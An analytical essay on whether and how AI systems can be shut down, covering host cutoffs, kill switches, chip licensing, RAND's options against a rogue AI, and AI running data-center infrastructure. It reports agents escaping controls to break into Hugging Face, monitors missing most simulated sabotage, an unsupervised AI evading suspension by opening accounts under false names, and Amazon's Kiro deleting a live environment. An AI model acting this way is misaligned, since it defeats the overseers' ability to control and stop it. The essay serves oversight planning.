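Competition can also give a host a reason to cut off a customer. Google, Amazon and SpaceX all develop their own models, and a host might gain customers if a rival's model became slow or unavailable. Anthropic made such a decision as a supplier in June 2025, when it cut off most of the direct access to Claude that the coding company Windsurf had been buying. It gave less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.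 Windsurf was much smaller than Anthropic, and Anthropic had plenty of other customers for the same computing power.

A full cutoff would hurt both sides, so a host that wanted something from an AI operator would more plausibly threaten a smaller step, such as delivering new machines late or disabling a single service.

A customer's spending protects it less against the other reasons for a cutoff. A host facing a sanctions law or an order from its own government may have no choice, however much the customer pays. After a disaster that people blamed on a model, a host might fear lawsuits and a boycott more than the loss of a contract. Railway was suspended automatically, without a decision about Railway itself. The largest customers presumably have better safeguards against automatic suspension, but an error that disabled even one of Anthropic's main accounts would affect far more people than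 the Railway suspension did.

### Why an AI model has fewer places to go

The model itself is small enough to move easily. The Israeli unit's 8,000 terabytes is about 5,000 times the size of Kimi K3. Finding machines to run the model is difficult. WikiLeaks could run on almost any server, and Kiwi Farms could run on machines its owner controlled, but a large AI operator needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

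Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium chips, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon designs these chips and runs them in its own cloud, so Anthropic would have to switch to a different type of chip to move that work to another host. Its software can already use several types, but buying more chips takes time. InterCapital notes that deliveries under a deal signed in April 2026 for 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs start only in 2027. Replacing gigawatts of AI chips would take longer than the five weeks Parler needed to replace ordinary servers.

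Spreading work over several hosts, as Anthropic does, reduces the damage. If an operator loses a share $s$ of its capacity and was using a share $u$ of the total, the demand it can still serve is at most

$$\min\left(1,\frac{1-s}{u}\right)$$

An operator using 85% of its machines could lose a host with 10% of them and still serve everyone. If it lost a host with 30%, it could serve at most 82% of demand and would have to choose which customers to drop or slow down. The real figure would be lower at first, because the remaining machines might be the wrong type or in the wrong country. An essential system, such as the one that checks customers' passwords, might also turn out to run only on the lost host, as Railway's routing did.

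An AI system renting its own machines without a company behind it would have none of this protection. A host would lose almost nothing by closing an account renting eight chips, and a false name alone could justify immediate suspension for fraud. But like the owner of Kiwi Farms, the system could keep opening accounts elsewhere, perhaps faster than a person could and without getting tired. It would have trouble becoming its own host, as he eventually did, because accelerators are expensive. It would also be safe until a host learned what it was, which might take a long time at hosts that promise not to look at their customers' data.

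## Who can switch off an AI system and what stops them

Several parties can stop an AI system. A host can close the account it runs on, a hospital can withdraw the system's access to patient records, and an air force can destroy the building that houses the chips. The table lists the main means from narrowest to widest. The speeds are rough and don't include the time it takes to decide.

| Means | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Who else is hurt |
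|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials (the passwords and keys that let the system reach other software) | The customer, operator or host | Seconds to minutes | People whose work runs through the same keys |
| Closing an account | The host | Minutes | Everyone the account's owner serves |
| Stopping a cluster, a group of linked machines | The host or the data center's operator | Minutes | Other customers on those machines |
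| Cutting power | The site's operator, or a utility from outside | Minutes from inside; up to days from outside, while generators run | Every customer at the site, and possibly its neighbors |
| Isolating a network | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the site's operator | Minutes for one link; much longer for many | Everyone who uses those links |
| Striking a site | Armed forces | Minutes to hours once forces are in place | Workers, neighbors and anyone whose only data is there |

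The order is approximate because people can use the same means narrowly or broadly, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches*. Someone can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a carrier can block one address or thousands. The paper advises officials to look for the least disruptive means that would end the incident. That requires knowing where the trouble comes from, who controls the switch and how to reach them.

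Revoking a model's credentials leaves it running but cuts off its access to the systems they opened. If a triage assistant starts ordering the wrong tests, the hospital can cancel its access to the ordering system and let nurses take over. An operator can also withdraw a model from all its customers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but it needs help to withdraw copies it can't access, such as those on Amazon's Bedrock.

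### Cutting the power from outside

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection.

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want this option in a moderately serious emergency. In a catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extorts payments. The model's developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines it runs on. If the firm and the data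 center don't act, officials have to go to court, which takes time. The white paper treats a power cut as a weak backstop to that court order and assumes the agent can't quickly restart elsewhere.

### Company and state plans in late 2026

OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

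Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, it reported results from 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. Even an instant shutdown would therefore have stopped at most half of them. The attacks were designed for the test, so the figure doesn't predict how often the monitors would miss ordinary misbehavior.

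In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on new AI safety rules, reviving a "kill switch" idea he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The official announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), calls for an independent body to keep checking that the switch works. In November, his experts recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain its system. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). These are proposals for legislation, and an order to a developer wouldn't stop a copy that the developer can't reach.

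### Chips that need a license to run

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, proposed building controls into the hardware. Every data center AI chip would contain a protected security module that checks for approved software and, where the rules require one, a current operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, and the module would block the chip if the license lapsed.

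CNAS mainly had export controls in mind for chip licenses, but the same licenses could stop chips that were running a dangerous model. Unlike an ordinary machine, a licensed chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. The license period determines how soon it stops. With 30-day licenses and evenly spread renewal dates, chips would run for 15 days on average after renewals stopped, and some for 30. One-day licenses would stop them within a day, but a day-long fault in the licensing system could also take down the AI that hospitals use.

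Many chips already have parts of this design, though CNAS warned that existing versions aren't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to close the gaps. Officials would also need a register of who owns the chips, and sometimes inspections. Only a few allied countries would have to agree, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips is in those countries. Two years later, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that policy proposals still relied on hardware mechanisms that engineers had largely not examined.

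Chips without the module would also remain in use for years. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a module, the old chips would make up at most an eighth of the total after three years. But they could still provide nearly as much computing power as the whole world had when the rule began.

### RAND's three options against a widely spread AI

All these methods work best on machines whose location is known. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the research organization RAND, considered a far worse case. He assumed that an AI had spread or was about to spread around the world, could function without human maintainers, and threatened human well-being and the survival of the US government. He examined three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

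A nuclear explosion in space produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a wide area. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, possibly enough to ruin small components. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centers may be at least as well shielded. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong field, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

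The pulses could also wreck power grids, which people would need in order to keep fighting the AI. The explosions would look to other nuclear powers like a first strike. Vermeer doubts anyone could meet all the conditions for using this option, and says cutting power to a data center cluster or a region would probably be better if officials knew where the targets were.

A worldwide internet shutdown would aim to keep copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. One method requires control of nearly all the largest backbone networks, most of which are probably outside the United States. Another depends on the 12 organizations that run the root servers of the internet's naming system, nine of which are American. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,500 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and private links.

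The internet's designers gave it many redundant paths, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete. It would still disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems. It also wouldn't delete any copies of the AI, so people would have to organize their deletion without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is a specialized counter-AI, which could take two forms. The first would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. The second would find the rogue system and remove it. Both would need advanced hacking abilities, and either could escape human control or damage the machines it was meant to recover. Vermeer suspects that a counter-AI restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win. A counter-AI's main advantage would be lawful access to whole data centers. He considers this option the most promising of the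 three but calls it highly speculative.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan joint action with partners in advance and prioritize prevention. His assumptions are much harsher than current conditions. A frontier model needs expensive machines to run at normal speed, and fairly few companies own most of these machines. Persuading those companies to act would be more effective than a nuclear explosion overhead, at least until such models run well on ordinary computers.

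### What officials did in RAND's simulated crisis

In 2025 RAND also ran a two-hour crisis exercise four times, with a different group each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

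All four groups tried to shut down the infected machines and disconnect vital infrastructure, but found they didn't know which systems to unplug first, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how it would affect the public. The companies that built and ran the machines would have to help, and some of those companies were foreign.

The right response also depended on who was responsible. Participants thought the attack would be an act of war if China was behind it, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. They identified some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

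Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. Many thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND also started the scenario after the agents had spread. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how such a crisis would unfold, but good evidence that experienced people had no plan for one. Smith and colleagues list a detailed response plan among the three capabilities that participants most wanted.

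### The person who decides gets the blame

Cutting the power stops the machine an AI system runs on, but someone has to give the order, and that person's interests may differ from everyone else's. People who say "we can always unplug it" are usually thinking of the hardware rather than this decision.

Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real. A real attack would do $1 billion of damage, and switching off the model for a day would cost its users $10 million. Switching it off is clearly worthwhile, since it prevents $50 million of expected damage. In general, it is worthwhile when

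$$p>\frac{C}{D}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the danger is real, $C$ is the cost of the outage and $D$ is the damage it would prevent. Here the threshold is only 1%.

The manager on duty, however, has to consider blame. If the manager shuts the system down, then in 19 cases out of 20 the alarm is false, and thousands of angry customers know who caused the outage. In the other case the shutdown works, so there may be little proof that anything would have happened. If an outage brings the manager one unit of blame either way, and missing a real attack brings ten, the expected blame for waiting is only half a unit, so the manager waits.

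OpenAI's 30-minute rule is sensible because staff have to justify letting an agent continue. The rule is much easier to apply to a single agent than to a model that a thousand hospitals use.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu without warning. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they were attached to its manner. Within about a day, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

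Users and their subscription fees were enough to produce this result without any action by GPT-4o. The decision was also a product change that was easy to reverse. A company that believed a model was dangerous would presumably hold out longer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Users protested again, but this time the company didn't give in.

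### Hosts and countries have to act together

A manager who is willing to act may control only some of the machines. Suppose several hosts run copies of a dangerous model. Stopping costs each host 10, and each avoids damage worth 30, but only if they all stop. A host that stops while another carries on loses 10 for nothing. If there are $n$ hosts, and each thinks every other host will independently stop with probability $q$, stopping is worthwhile only if

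$$q^{\,n-1}>\frac{10}{30}$$

With four hosts, each must be at least 69% sure that each of the others will stop the model, and with ten, about 89% sure. Every host could want the model stopped and still keep running it because it doubts that the others will stop.

If stopping most of the copies would remove most of the danger, each host has a different reason to delay, because it would rather keep running while the others stop. Within one country, an order that binds every host solves both problems. Hosts could also solve them by promising in advance to stop if all the others do, provided somebody can check that the others have stopped. No authority can give such an order to both American and Chinese companies, which explains why the RAND participants wanted a channel to Beijing before they needed it.

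### A partial cutoff moves the work to rivals

If one operator stops its model, many of its customers will switch to a competitor. When only that model is dangerous, this is good because hospitals keep their service and the harmful system is no longer used. When a whole class of models is dangerous, the cutoff mainly moves revenue to competitors, and the operator that acted most responsibly may lose customers permanently.

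In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reports the argument that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This argument is stronger against a permanent national halt than against an emergency switch, because a country that can stop a faulty model in its own hospitals protects its patients even if the same model keeps running abroad.

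Rivals may also be unable to take all the work. If an operator with 30% of the market switches off its model while the others are using 85% of their machines, the others can absorb only about 41% of the displaced work. Customers left without service would have strong reasons to demand that the operator switch the model back on.

### Fallbacks get worse with time

An outage becomes more costly as nurses lose practice working without the software and hospitals reorganize around it. If the outage in the earlier example came to cost $100 million instead of $10 million, the chance of disaster that justifies switching the system off would rise from 1% to 10%. At a 5% chance, officials would once have switched it off but would now be right to wait, even though the danger and their ability to switch it off had not changed.

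Switching off an AI system could do more expected harm than leaving it on, even if someone were brave enough to give the order and all the hosts agreed. This is the most serious problem with the claim that "we can always unplug it". McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organizations need a plan for it.

### Selective and rehearsed cutoffs

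Defenders of the claim can reply that hardly anyone needs to switch everything off at once. A good cutoff would be selective and rehearsed, with spare capacity to take over the essential work.

Switching off only part of an AI system causes less disruption and draws less blame than switching off all of it. Axios reports that MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, already sells a switch that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account. A hospital could stop an assistant from ordering tests and still let it summarize records. This works only if the hospital knows which function is at fault.

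Rehearsing a shutdown keeps the fallback usable and shows how much work an outage loses. Suppose a hospital gets work worth 100 a year with AI and 40 without it. If it runs without AI for four days a year and gets nothing from the affected work on those days, it loses about 1.1, or less than 2% of the 60 that AI adds. It could reduce the risk to patients by practicing in one department at a time. Regular drills would also help the manager who has to decide whether to switch the system off, since people are less likely to blame someone for a procedure they have all been through.

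Spare capacity is expensive if it has to cover every customer. But if hospitals, power grids and other essential customers account for a fifth of demand, an operator using 85% of its machines could lose more than four-fifths of all its machines and still serve them. It would need to decide beforehand which customers to serve first, and the remaining machines would have to be able to do the work. If the model is the problem, those machines would also need a different model that the essential customers have already tested.

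The reply is convincing for one model or one company. The Pentagon replaced Claude during a war, and customers who lost two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 could use its others. The reply is much less convincing for a cutoff of all advanced AI, when the only backup would be older software and people who remember how to do the work. Keeping those people in practice costs money every year, and a hospital short of nurses will be tempted to cancel practice drills.

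## AI systems that run and design their own computing infrastructure

The companies that would have to carry out a shutdown now use AI to run and design parts of their own infrastructure. AI has set the cooling controls at some sites for years, but technicians still do nearly all the physical repairs. The table roughly describes large operators in late 2026.

| Layer | What AI does | Who makes the change | What people could fall back on |
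|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Chooses settings for fans, pumps and chillers | At some sites the AI system, within fixed limits | Conventional automatic controls, which use more energy |
| Job scheduling | Finds better rules for assigning work to machines | Ordinary software that follows those rules | The old rules |
| Fault repair | Diagnoses software faults and proposes fixes | An engineer, or an agent with an engineer's permissions | Engineers, if their own tools still work |
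| Serving code and chip-level programs | Writes most new code at some companies | Usually an agent, with a person directing or reviewing | The existing code, with slower changes |
| Chip design | Rewrites circuits and arranges them on the chip | Engineers, after automatic checks | Conventional design software and more time |
| Physical repair | Inspects equipment and moves servers at a few sites | Technicians | Technicians |
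| Grid operation | Makes forecasts, reads reports and adjusts data centers' demand | Grid operators and conventional automatic controls | The same operators and controls |

At some layers of the infrastructure, people could not do the work by hand. For example, no team could assign millions of computing jobs to machines every day, but ordinary software did so long before large language models existed. The practical fallback is usually older software and people who know how to run it.

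### Cooling

DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reports that in 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers, which people then applied. Google reported that this reduced the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. By 2018 the system was setting the controls directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within safety limits. The data center's own control system checked these choices before applying them. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% within months as the system collected more data.

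People set the limits and could take over at any time. If the AI system failed, the site went back to ordinary automatic controls.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulated building. Meta reported that the controller cut supply fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. Penn State software that also trains in a virtual data center could cut cooling energy by 25%, according to Tkacik's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (2026). But Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. A site with badly tuned controls has more to gain than one that engineers have already tuned.

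Losing an AI system of this kind would usually cost little. Suppose a 100-megawatt site needs 10 megawatts for cooling under conventional controls, and AI reduces that by 30%. Going back to conventional controls would add 3 megawatts, or about $200 an hour at typical industrial prices. The loss would be larger at a site built with less cooling equipment in expectation of the savings, because the site might have to slow its chips on hot days.

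### Scheduling and chip-level programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to write many variations of a program. Automatic tests score each one, and the system builds the next round from the best. Google used it early on to improve Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in its data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so a good scheduler balances the use of both. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a simple scheduling rule that had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

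AlphaEvolve designed a scheduling rule for Borg, Google's cluster manager, that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Engineers can read and debug the rule, and Borg can run it without AlphaEvolve. If Google switched AlphaEvolve off, it would keep the 0.7% but lose future improvements. Infrastructure therefore depends less immediately on AI that designs part of it than on AI that has to keep running it, as long as people understand the design well enough to maintain it.

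AlphaEvolve also rewrites kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a particular calculation. Google Cloud reports that it sped up an important kernel in Gemini, Google's main model, by 23% and thereby reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The two numbers imply how much of the training time the kernel took. If its share was $f$, then

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01$$

which gives about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only 5%, so large overall gains require improving many kernels.

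Kernels suit this method because a computer can time each candidate on a real chip and reject any that gives wrong answers. But the tests cover only the cases someone included, so they could miss a subtle fault like the ones that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had gone from pilot tests to regular use in Google's infrastructure. Google DeepMind (2026) says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google could still do this work without AlphaEvolve, but it would fall behind a competitor that had a similar tool.

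### What the code-share figures count

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. The same month, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while Google counted how often a person was involved.

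Suppose a company makes 100 code changes of equal size. People direct 88 of them, and agents make the other 12 on their own. Even if agents write 90% of the lines across all 100, 88% of the changes still need a person. An engineer can direct a change without writing any code, for example by asking for a feature, rejecting the first version and accepting the second.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that, by Google's count, AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, with developers reviewing the output. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, an automated news summary, gives a similar figure for Anthropic, over 80% of the code merged into production by May 2026. These percentages don't measure how much of a change a person understood before approving it.

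The volume of code is a reason to worry about how well people can check it. Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae. If an engineer used to spend one hour a day reviewing code and now spends six, each line gets about 13% as much attention. PulseAugur also mentions an AI migration of 50 million lines in a single day. Reading that much code at one line per second, without sleeping, would take one person about 19 months. People must rely on tests, samples and other AI systems instead. That may be sensible, but it gives them less practice with the code itself.

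More code hasn't produced a similar increase in the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

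Google's account is less consistent. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from start to finish. On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That definition covers an engineer accepting code from Gemini, so Kavukcuoglu's statement is compatible with people steering most of the work. It is harder to reconcile with the report's finding, unless the situation changed within weeks or AI mainly replaced effort that the lab would otherwise have found elsewhere.

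### Chip design

Designers first describe a chip's circuits in a specialized programming language. Software turns the description into detailed circuits. The designers then arrange these on the chip, check everything, and send the files to a factory. AI now does some of the work at several of these stages.

Google's AlphaChip does part of a chip's layout by placing large blocks of circuitry one at a time. It gets a higher score for layouts with short wires and little crowding. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that AlphaChip takes hours, rather than weeks or months, to produce layouts that match or beat those made by people, and that Google has used its layouts in three generations of TPUs.

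In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce AlphaChip's method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, generally did better. AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the critics had skipped the stage in which the system learns from earlier chips, given it far less computing power, stopped its training too soon and tested it on outdated designs.

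These objections are serious because learning from earlier chips is central to the method. But the Google designs that AlphaChip learned from aren't public, so outsiders can't fully repeat Google's test. Google's continued use of the layouts is evidence that they work, but it doesn't show that good conventional software would have done worse. If the critics are right, Google would lose very little by giving up AlphaChip.

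By 2025 AI was also changing the circuits. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices, and the modified circuit had to pass checks that it still worked correctly. Google DeepMind's 2026 update quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Engineers can use a circuit they find counterintuitive if they can prove that it gives the right output for every input. But they need to trust the software that does the proving, and the circuit may be harder to modify later.

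OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño, an inference accelerator, in June 2026. OpenAI said its own models helped take the chip from design to production in nine months. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Made A Chip And It Is Fast'*, OpenAI reported in August that Jalapeño did up to 1.9 times as much work per watt in tests, with up to 3.6 times lower delay, and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Broadcom's decades of chip design experience may also have shortened the work, so we can't tell from the nine-month schedule how much time the models saved.

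OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes how the company's models improved circuits for Jalapeño and rewrote parts of the circuit descriptions for a flagship GPU from the chip designer AMD. Conventional software from Synopsys checked that the rewritten AMD circuits behaved the same way as the originals. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to 凤凰网's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), a Chinese news report. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacturing.

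*OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the project fitted a year of development into less than five months. The 14% figure covers power, performance and area together, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the gain came from each, so the GPU won't necessarily be 14% faster. AMD also hasn't confirmed which products will use the changes. Even a small improvement would be notable, because AMD's engineers had been refining these circuits for years.

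AI models now help design chips that will run later models, but people and conventional software still control several steps between a model's proposed changes and a finished chip. AMD's engineers chose which changes to accept, Synopsys's software checked them, and a factory has to make the chips. If AMD lost access to OpenAI's models, it could still build the improved GPU from the files it already has, but its next design would probably take longer.

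### Repairs by software agents

A software agent can read logs much faster than an engineer. In December 2025, Amazon introduced an agent that investigates outages and recommends fixes, and said the agent had found the root cause in more than 86% of internal cases. According to PulseAugur's summary, one of Anthropic's models went further and fixed over 800 errors in the company's API, the interface other software uses to reach Claude, reducing the error rate by a factor of 1,000.

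An agent with permission to make changes can also cause an outage. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The service was down for about 13 hours. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* reported that the outage affected only a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China.

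Amazon denied that AI was at fault. In a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, it blamed "misconfigured access controls" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. Changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers in this incident and one other didn't need it. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

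The two accounts are mostly compatible. Kiro could have chosen a destructive action, and a person could have failed to limit its permissions. The claim that Kiro's involvement was a "coincidence" is less convincing if the employees' account is right, because an engineer making the change by hand might have stopped before deleting a working system. But an engineer could also have made the same mistake, and a second approval would probably have caught it either way.

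### Physical repair and grid operation

An agent can restart a server but can't replace its power supply. Robots have taken over some of the easier physical jobs. Naver, a South Korean internet company, opened a data center in Sejong in 2023 where one robot stores and fetches servers and another carries loads of up to 400 kilograms. Novva, which runs data centers in Utah, has used a four-legged robot to patrol and take temperature readings. Replacing parts is harder because a robot has to work around dense cables and, in newer AI servers, hoses full of coolant. No large operator has publicly shown robots doing most of its repairs.

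AI's role in running the grid is also mostly advisory. Conventional software calculates which power plants should run, and AI improves the forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. In 2025 California's grid operator began testing generative AI that reads reports of equipment outages, which staff would otherwise search themselves.

AI has a more direct role in adjusting its own demand for power. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from the startup Emerald AI reduced the electricity use of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours during peak demand, mainly by slowing or delaying less urgent work. If large data centers did this routinely, grid operators could connect more of them with fewer new power plants than they would otherwise need. The operators would then depend on that software to reduce demand at peak times, such as the hottest afternoons of the year.

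### When the repair tool needs the system it repairs

A circular dependence exists when a system is needed to repair or restart the thing it runs on. For example, most power plants need electricity to start, so grid operators keep a few that can start on their own, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to restart the rest.

Facebook's outage in October 2021 involved a circular dependence. A mistake during maintenance disconnected the company's data centers from one another and from the internet, which also disabled the internal tools that engineers would have used to fix the problem. The company had to send people to the data centers, where security measures slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

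Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, came from ordinary automation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program writes plans for the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services need. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. One copy checked that its plan was current, but it was running unusually slowly, and by the time it applied the plan, it was overwriting a newer one. Another copy, which was deleting old plans, then deleted that one and left the record for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia empty. The automation couldn't repair the record, so people had to correct it by hand.

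Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes. Before they could finish the repair, they had to get some of their internal tools working again, which they did about 37 minutes later. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

Most of the disruption came after that. Amazon's system for managing physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them, but the attempts timed out faster than it could complete them. No established procedure covered this, so engineers experimented carefully until they found that limiting new work and restarting selected machines helped. Services returned to normal at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the disruption began. Servers already running stayed healthy throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones.

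Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, says that when Amazon's cloud failed, some customers had instructions for switching to a backup by hand, but the instructions relied on Amazon controls that were no longer available. The outage also took ChatGPT offline, according to the Financial Times, so an engineer who normally asked ChatGPT for help with Amazon's cloud would have lost that help at the same time.

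Repair agents could reduce the average outage and still make the worst ones longer. Suppose an agent fixes a typical fault in 10 minutes and practiced engineers need 60. If the agent fails along with the system, engineers who have lost practice need 300. When a share $c$ of outages also disables the agent, the average repair takes

$$10(1-c)+300c$$

minutes. With $c$ at 5%, that is 24.5 minutes, less than half of what the engineers used to need, but one outage in 20 lasts five hours. The agent shortens the average as long as $c$ is below about 17%. A company that tracks only its average repair time would see a clear improvement and might cut the staff it needs for the five-hour cases.

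If an AI system balanced the grid that powered it, each would depend on the other. In a blackout, batteries and generators would keep the system running at first, so it could help restart the power plants, provided the communication links also had backup power. If the restart took longer than the fuel lasted, people would have to finish it without the system.

A company can break most of these loops by keeping a second repair system elsewhere. One eight-chip machine can run a model like Kimi K3, and 1,000 liters of diesel would power it for about 11 days, not counting cooling. The backup has to use a different host, network and set of passwords, and someone has to test it. If it runs the same model as the main system, it may make the same mistakes.

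### Operating the machines and controlling them

Operating a system means making its routine decisions, such as how fast a fan should turn. Controlling it means being able to overrule, replace or stop whatever makes those decisions. An airliner's autopilot operates the plane for most of a flight, but the pilots can switch it off. Google's cooling system had a similar arrangement in 2018, which depended on data center staff being able to take over.

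After the October 2025 outage, Amazon disabled the faulty address automation worldwide until it could add protections. Although the automation ran a vital part of the cloud, people could still turn it off because they owned the system, could reach the machines, held the necessary credentials, and knew how to manage without it for a while.

There is little sign that companies are losing ownership of their data centers, chips and software, and AI systems can't legally own anything. But an owner that can't run a site without its AI system has fewer practical choices, just as a hospital that owns its emergency department may have no good way to run it without triage software.

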